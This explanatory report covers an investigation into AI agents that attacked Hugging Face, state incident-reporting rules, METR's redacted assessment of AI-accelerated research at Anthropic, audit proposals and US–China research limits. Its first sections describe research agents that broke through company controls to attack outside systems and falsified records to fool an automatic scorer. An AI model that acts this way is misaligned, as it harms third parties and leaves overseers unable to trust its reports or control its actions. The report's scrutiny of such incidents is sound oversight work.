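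For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The fuller data changed the findings considerably. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. It was actually the name of an agent that handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments.

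More data and extra time to ask a better question both seem to have helped the investigators make the second discovery. They found falsified entries in 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, so a random set of 285 would have contained about 21 such transcripts. They may well have had examples during the second visit and missed them, because an earlier search for deception had failed to pick them up.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses that remained in their investigation. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 word-for-word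 extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that, except in places they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions (redaction was a larger problem in METR's later assessment of Anthropic). They also admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions.

Their report still gave outsiders much information that OpenAI's earlier statements had not. Besides reporting the number of agents and the falsified records, they found that no agent tried to alert a person and that only three to six considered it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. They also described the agents' instructions, which were to use only one specified weakness in the target. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own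 report left out the prompt.

The two reports of 26 August therefore differ in how independently their findings were checked. Outsiders examined what the agents did in the week of the attack. The public has only OpenAI's word for what its staff saw in May and June, although the account is embarrassing enough to the company to be fairly credible. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation. Investigators would need some say over the period they examine if they are to cover missed warnings.

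### Whether state reporting rules would have helped

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Each deadline applies only if the event meets the legal definition, and it is doubtful that the break-in did.

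Three of California's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the break-in suggests that it injured anyone or caused damage on that scale.

That leaves deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows greater catastrophic risk. The break-in arguably qualifies. ExploitGym's creators meant it to provoke attacks on the test's own targets, not on OpenAI or Hugging Face. Some agents falsified records, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Breaking through a company's controls is also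 not quite the same as deceiving the company.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. On 22 August, OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included critical failures of technical controls that gave evidence of increased risk. The break-in might well have met that definition, but the state then rewrote the act to follow California's more closely, so the same doubts will probably arise there.

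If the incident did qualify, the 15 days would run from "discovering" it, under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces. Several dates could count as the discovery. The calculation below assumes that New York's period would start at the same moment.

| Possible date of discovery | California's deadline | New York's deadline, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: staff see the message board | 10 June | 29 May |
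| 27 June: security alarm | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find the takeover of the software library | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The last date is the most natural reading of when the clock started, and OpenAI's public statement came before both of the resulting deadlines. The rules would have produced an earlier warning only if the clock had started with one of the earlier signs. Counting from 5 July, California's report would have been due a week after the attack ended. New York's would have been due by 8 July, leaving officials only three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face to see a danger to other companies that OpenAI's own leaders had not seen.

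A report to the state would not have informed the public directly, either. In California, outsiders cannot use a public records request to check whether OpenAI filed one. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents. The reports can also be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine says the required contents include the incident's date, its nature and whether it involved a frontier model. A company could probably meet those requirements without mentioning that it had dismissed an alarm three weeks earlier.

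Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, according to the bill text that Sidley Austin reproduces. Hugging Face could have done so on 16 July, but it could not yet have said whose model was responsible. New York's reports will also go to state officials.

### Whether OpenAI had good reasons to wait

Protecting others affected by the incident is a weak reason for delaying disclosure here, because the main victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed the break-in first and was asking for more detail. Hugging Face had also had to investigate without knowing who was behind it. Between cutting off the agents on 13 July and hearing from OpenAI on 20 July, it called in forensic specialists and informed the police. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a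 model it could run on its own computers. Faster disclosure could not have shortened that week, since OpenAI did not know who was responsible either, but better monitoring could have.

The owners of the other accounts had a stronger claim to confidentiality. OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July. Its August report refers to one service only as "Organization 1", which protected that company without delaying the rest of the report.

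The need for repairs justifies some of the delay. Hugging Face took three days to close the flaws in its own systems and then announce the break-in. OpenAI's position was harder because the agents had exploited flaws in software made by another company, JFrog, which needed time to fix them. OpenAI also had to contain its models. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, stopped training the main research model on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. These were good reasons to withhold technical details in July, but they don't apply to the fact that staff had let a test continue after an alarm, which would have been of almost no use to an attacker.

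Other AI developers might have gained a lot from a private warning in late May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed their own agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have set up similar boards, and with a warning, those developers would have known what to look for. To give one, OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the behaviour was important.

The best argument for waiting is accuracy. If METR and Redwood had published after their first visit, their report would have been wrong about how the agents organised themselves and would have missed the falsified records. Their final report appeared 28 days after they agreed terms, which is quick for an investigation of this size, though it could probably have been somewhat quicker. They proposed a broader set of data on 3 August and received most of what they needed on 15 August. OpenAI said assembling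 everything would take substantial time. They returned their last revisions on 21 August, five days before publication.

Accuracy is a better reason to delay an explanation than to delay the basic facts. When Hugging Face published on 16 July, it said that it did not know which model had attacked it. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that later corrections are not a failure of public reporting if a company dates them instead of silently changing its claims. OpenAI dated its July updates. It could have used one of them to say that it had received alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and waited until the August report to explain why it had not stopped the tests.

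## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the evidence removed from it

OpenAI removed little of importance from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report on METR's next large investigation, begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

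METR wanted to know how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development. If a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and may speed up the work even more. The size of this speedup therefore affects how long regulators and safety researchers have to prepare.

### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

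Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. It also shared figures on staff numbers, employees' use of AI, and the computing power used for each area of training, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

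*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to. It could analyse the scores Anthropic supplied and question the people who produced them, but it could not confirm the scores by running the models itself.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, although the contract included it. This was a serious loss because Bostrom's argument that secrecy can protect a careful leader depends on the leader using its lead for safety, and the check could have provided evidence of whether Anthropic does.

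METR disclosed that one of its team members had a conflict of interest. The person had discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

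The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the tasks. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly anything had changed, so the benchmarks alone are weak evidence for a doubling.

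Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible explanations: either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR combined the benchmark results with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to other work. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

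METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. At 80%, AI would account for about 11 of the 14 extra index points a year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

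In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But even if the figure were right, it could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress, because some of the work does not get faster. If AI speeds up a share f of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest alone, then

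overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12).

With f at 55%, the overall speed-up is about 2. The other 45% might be time spent waiting for training runs. Unless AI also shortened that wait, the speed-up would rise only to about 2.2 even if the first 55% took no time at all.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the share of work that AI speeds up can keep growing, and progress could accelerate well beyond a factor of 2.2. The evidence Anthropic removed includes METR's details about bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge one of the most important parts of the forecast.

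### What Anthropic removed and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR could discuss the rise in the benchmark index, its analysis of the uncertainty, and some of what staff said in interviews and polls. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld evidence as key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let a company get the same ability from less computing power. The public report also gives no separate speed-up for each stage of training. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted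 to hide.

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post on X and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, according to Brinsa, who credits the Associated Press with reporting the post. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

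Anthropic's reason for removing evidence is plausible for some of it. If AI had sped up one stage of training far more than the others, a competitor who saw the evidence would learn where to invest. Bostrom's argument implies that anyone who fears a close race might also want to keep that information private. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits.

The reason is less convincing for forecasts. A forecast that the next model will score 20 points higher gives a competitor a target but not a method, and governments need such forecasts to prepare. Publishing them could still encourage competitors to spend more, which is some reason to give them to governments first.

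METR published its benchmark estimate and the reasons to doubt it, so readers can judge for themselves whether progress has roughly doubled. The redactions leave them much less evidence for judging the 80% guess and the outlook over the next year. Those conclusions matter more for risk, because an acceleration caused by a wave of hiring might soon end, while one caused by AI could lead to further acceleration.

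METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. That is a good reason to let more people read the evidence, because experts could reasonably disagree about it and the public is getting the opinion of one small team. If the evidence clearly pointed to one answer, a competent evaluator could report that answer and little would be lost. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

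### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already published its own account of the acceleration in its risk report of 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold acceleration as an early warning threshold.

METR also saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, this version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

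Anthropic could defend the public wording, since its best estimate was below two and it had reason to think the true figure might be lower still. But with so much uncertainty, a difference of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful. The public report presented a close call as a fairly firm denial and left out the company's own view that it might have crossed the threshold.

This was more misleading than a redaction, which shows readers that something is missing. Nobody could tell from the public wording that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private, and the public learned of it only because METR had both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the risk report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning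 threshold.

Parts of the August report were unflattering to Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have disclosed that. The softened wording on acceleration may have come from ordinary caution about committing to a number, though it favoured the company.

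METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's handling of this subject in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of the February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and vague questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

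On 10 November, five days after METR's review of the August report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for progress accelerated by AI. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the statement, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be candid about risks. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

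### Models that nobody outside can use

People outside AI companies usually follow progress by watching releases. They can test a new model within hours and compare it with the last one. This works only if companies release their best models fairly soon after building them. The August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. OpenAI also never meant to sell the main research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

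METR dated each internal-only model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put these models on the same timeline as the publicly released ones. People outside the company have no launch date for Model 2, although it may have been helping researchers to build its successor.

Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had already published the 1.7 figure in a report on one of its released models. This increase is smaller than the estimate's uncertainty. It matters more that the internal models stayed on the faster trend after Mythos Preview, because this makes a lasting change more likely than a one-time jump.

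The public record had been of some use, however. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had still expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people surprised by METR's findings should have taken the companies' own statements more seriously. He has a point, but companies that sell AI and raise money from investors have a reason to exaggerate their progress, and it is hard to know how much weight to give their estimates when the evidence is secret.

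If progress doubles in speed, the doubling time D in the lag formula falls by half. A publication lag of L months then puts outsiders behind by

2^(L/(D/2)) = (2^(L/D))²,

which is the square of the old gap. If a six-month lag used to leave them behind by a factor of 2, it now leaves them behind by a factor of 4. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the gap would be about 2.5, and with its upper figure of 3 it would be 8. A company that wanted to keep outsiders no further behind than before would have to publish in half the time.

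Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and the August report described the situation about a month earlier. If the next report follows after another six months, readers will be relying on information about seven months old just before it appears. On the AECI scale, where progress adds points instead of multiplying, the index would rise by about 9 points in that time at the old rate and about 17 at the new one. A reporting schedule that was adequate in 2025 therefore now leaves nearly twice as much progress unreported.

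On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

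The article describes what employees believe, which outsiders cannot check because they cannot test the models. But Model 2 and the break-in at Hugging Face make the central claim credible. If the companies do keep their strongest models internal, they will reduce both the danger of misuse by customers and how much outsiders know. SB 53 would not require a public report on such a model, even if thousands of employees and agents used it every day. METR could have supplied some of this information, but it did not test any of Anthropic's unreleased models.

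### How the terms of METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times since 2025. In the earlier reviews, METR assessed a risk report that Anthropic had written, including what Anthropic had removed from the public version. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report on sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the full text.

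The May review had a different weakness. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company's report relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Relying on unpublished evidence can leave readers with little to check, even in a report with no redactions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

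| Review | Redactions | What METR told readers about them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | In Anthropic's report | Justified on balance and accurately marked |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | In Anthropic's report | METR read the full version and discussed the redactions |
| May 2026, automated research | None for METR to comment on | Much of the evidence was non-public anyway |
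| November 2026, automated research, August report | In METR's review | METR described all those important to its conclusions |
| November 2026, pace of AI research | In METR's assessment | They covered a majority of the most informative evidence |

By November, METR was gathering its own evidence instead of only checking Anthropic's arguments, and Anthropic was deciding how much of METR's text the public could read. METR had more access than before but also had to leave more out, probably because a company that shows an evaluator its training data and forecasts has more to protect than one that shares a draft report. In its four-company report earlier in the year, METR had been able to tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

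Anthropic extended METR's access again in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members have company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

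In the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. METR had less protection in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. But a company without a veto can still control what evidence is published, and a conclusion without its evidence persuades mainly people who already trust METR.

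Anthropic said in October that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access so that they can understand as much as the company does. Evaluators came closer to that in 2026, but the gap between what they know and what everyone else knows may have widened, because METR now knows a great deal that it cannot repeat.

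### Proposals for sharing more of the evidence

Cotra had argued for a different approach in September, while her colleagues were still working at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies and evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic did not come close to this standard. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report did, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

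She argues that publication would help competitors as well as the public, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for rival companies to share detailed safety information in private. They learn about each other's methods mostly from public reports, which are often too vague for them to copy those methods. Like Bostrom, she expects outside scientists to have better incentives than insiders. Publication would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose the friendliest evaluator.

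Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property. Her argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safety methods and incidents, which other developers can use to prevent harm. It is weaker for details of how to train better models, and Anthropic says those details are what it removed in November.

METR's May review was more specific, recommending that Anthropic survey more employees, frame the questions better, offer more precise answers, and report other evidence that would give earlier signs of acceleration. A larger survey would improve the evidence, but outsiders could check the conclusions only if Anthropic also published the questions and a summary of the answers. Publishing these should do the company little harm, since competitors could not learn how to train a model from how much faster employees feel they work.

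*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors with deep access verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Brundage had left OpenAI partly because of limits on publishing. The paper argues that public transparency alone is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details private and interpreting them takes expertise. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's assessment would not meet the highest level, since it depended on data that Anthropic supplied.

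Governments have begun to require audits or press companies to accept them. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the pace METR estimated, about three years of progress at the old rate would take place between July 2026 and January 2028. An annual audit also has the same problem as a six-monthly risk report.

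The White House deadline is much sooner. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made a voluntary agreement to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

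Audits could correct some of the problems at Anthropic. An auditor who compared the private and public versions of the August risk report could have objected before publication instead of 83 days later. But an audit by itself lets the public check only whether somebody qualified has looked. A congressional subpoena, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz supports, would have the same limit. Legislators could see the evidence and question the people who produced it, but the public could check the legislators' conclusions only if they published enough of that evidence.

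A second evaluator could partly check METR's assessment without the redacted evidence being published. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face and others. One of them could study the redacted evidence and estimate the acceleration before seeing METR's figure. If the two estimates were close, outsiders would have more reason to trust METR's judgment, though both would still depend on Anthropic's data. If one group estimated 1.2 and the other 2.5, the public would learn that the evidence was too ambiguous to support a confident number.

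The public could check the conclusion itself only if Anthropic released evidence. Every month or two, Anthropic could publish the AECI score of its best internal model and the date when most employees got access to it, without revealing how it was trained. Outsiders could then calculate the trend themselves and would no longer depend on launch dates. They could not confirm a score without access to the model, but an evaluator with employee-like access could rerun some of the tests.

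Anthropic could also set an expiry date for redactions. Estimates of algorithmic progress from 2026 should be less useful to a competitor by late 2027, particularly if the field is moving twice as fast as before. For forecasts, Anthropic could publish a hash of each one when it makes it, as it did for unfixed software flaws, and reveal the forecast once the model it describes is finished. Readers would see the forecast too late to prepare for that model, but they would learn how accurate Anthropic's private forecasts are and how seriously to take its next warning.

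## Limits on research collaboration between the United States and China

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it might have helped competitors. The American and Chinese governments similarly limit contact between researchers to keep valuable knowledge from each other. Several studies have measured how the early American limits affected scientists' work. No comparable study has measured how the limits affected knowledge of AI risk, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

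### The restrictions since 2018

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that about 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

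In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which it said would counter Chinese economic espionage. Yet *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many concerned researchers who had taken federal money without disclosing all their Chinese positions and income. In *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial for the *Science* journals, Thorp (2022) saw very little evidence that anyone had passed on trade secrets. Espionage is hard to prove, so the lack of convictions does not show that none took place. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

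The two governments also had a science and technology agreement, which Lim (2024) describes as their first after they normalised relations in 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The US State Department justified the exclusion on grounds of national security.

American visa policy has been less consistent. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That August, President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students could come. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites a House committee report that accuses the Defense Department of failing to protect taxpayer-funded research. Simon argues that closing American laboratories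 to Chinese talent would require large new investments to replace the lost staff, and he sees little sign of them.

In March 2026, a dispute arose over new rules at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, that effectively barred papers from companies under US sanctions, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). Senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, accused the organisers of politicising academic work in a statement quoted in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

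NeurIPS (2026) apologised for the rule, explaining that, because of a misunderstanding with its lawyers, its handbook had mistakenly linked to a sanctions tool much broader than the law required. It reversed the rule within four days, but the Chinese federation still refuses to count papers at this year's conference when it assesses scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This gives Chinese scientists a reason to publish elsewhere.

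China has its own limits. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The journalist Nusca (2026) assumes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the purpose is to protect trade secrets, but this is not an official explanation. Published rules on foreign investment, in force since 1 July, also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

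### Effects on scientists with ties to both countries

Jia and colleagues studied American life scientists, and Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered American scientists in all technical fields, including computing.

| Study | Affected scientists | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
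|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 in the US who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 in the US who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not China | 2.1% fewer papers and 10.1% fewer citations in PubMed, a medical database |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 in China who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations and about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
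| Li and colleagues | 6,926 in the US with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year |

All three studies compare how much each group changed after 2018. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (after ÷ before, affected group) ÷ (after ÷ before, comparison group) − 1.

In the life sciences, average yearly citations fell from 341.9 to 127.5 in the affected group and from 105.8 to 44.1 in the comparison group. Both fell steeply because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. Citations fell to 37.3% of their earlier level in the affected group and 41.7% in the comparison group, so the effect is 0.373 ÷ 0.417 − 1, or about −10.5%. This is close to the full estimate, which also accounts for differences between individual scientists.

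The affected life scientists had published an average of 5.9 papers a year, so a 2.1% loss is about one paper every eight years. The influence of their work fell more than the number of papers they published. In interviews, 12 scientists described less NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Some of the damage may therefore appear only later, because projects that were never started would not have produced papers right away.

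The main alternative explanation for the decline is the pandemic, which disrupted work with China in the same years. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators. The affected scientists had also published about twice as much as the comparison group at the start, but the results were similar when the researchers reweighted the groups to make them comparable.

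The researchers in China replaced the American co-authors they had lost, but on average the replacements had weaker publication records. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss of top-journal papers was about four times what the Americans' share of the authorship would predict. If one of a paper's four authors is American, that share predicts that losing the American would leave the Chinese author with a quarter of a paper less, but the estimated loss is roughly a whole paper. By a rough calculation, researchers in China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of the 72,000 they would have published without these losses. The calculation is uncertain, partly because another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. China's output of top papers kept rising despite the losses.

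The study by Li and colleagues is the most relevant to AI because many scientists changed their research topics. Among scientists with Chinese ties, 92% were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95% of the others, and the departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Changing topics helped scientists keep their funding in less sensitive fields, but not in the most sensitive ones, such as nanotechnology and electronics.

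Funding may have fallen partly because some scientists stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of American scientists of Chinese origin, found that some were thinking of avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science. Researchers who want to avoid suspicion might also avoid studying how AI could help someone build a weapon, though governments need that research. This effect is plausible given the findings, but none of the three studies tested it.

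### Joint research on AI

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The number of joint American and Chinese papers increased, but both countries were also publishing far more in general. The researchers therefore calculated a score for each pair of countries,

z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation,

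where the expected number comes from random networks that preserve roughly how many joint papers and partner countries each country had. Italian researchers, for example, wrote 198 papers with French colleagues in 2021 and Tunisians wrote only 52. But the 52 were about 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's, so the Tunisian tie was stronger for its size.

On this measure, the United States and China have been moving apart since the early 2000s, in joint papers and in citations, so the China Initiative, which began in 2018, cannot have started the trend. Politics may not explain all of it either, because the most productive countries in Europe also moved apart, even though no government was trying to separate French and German scientists.

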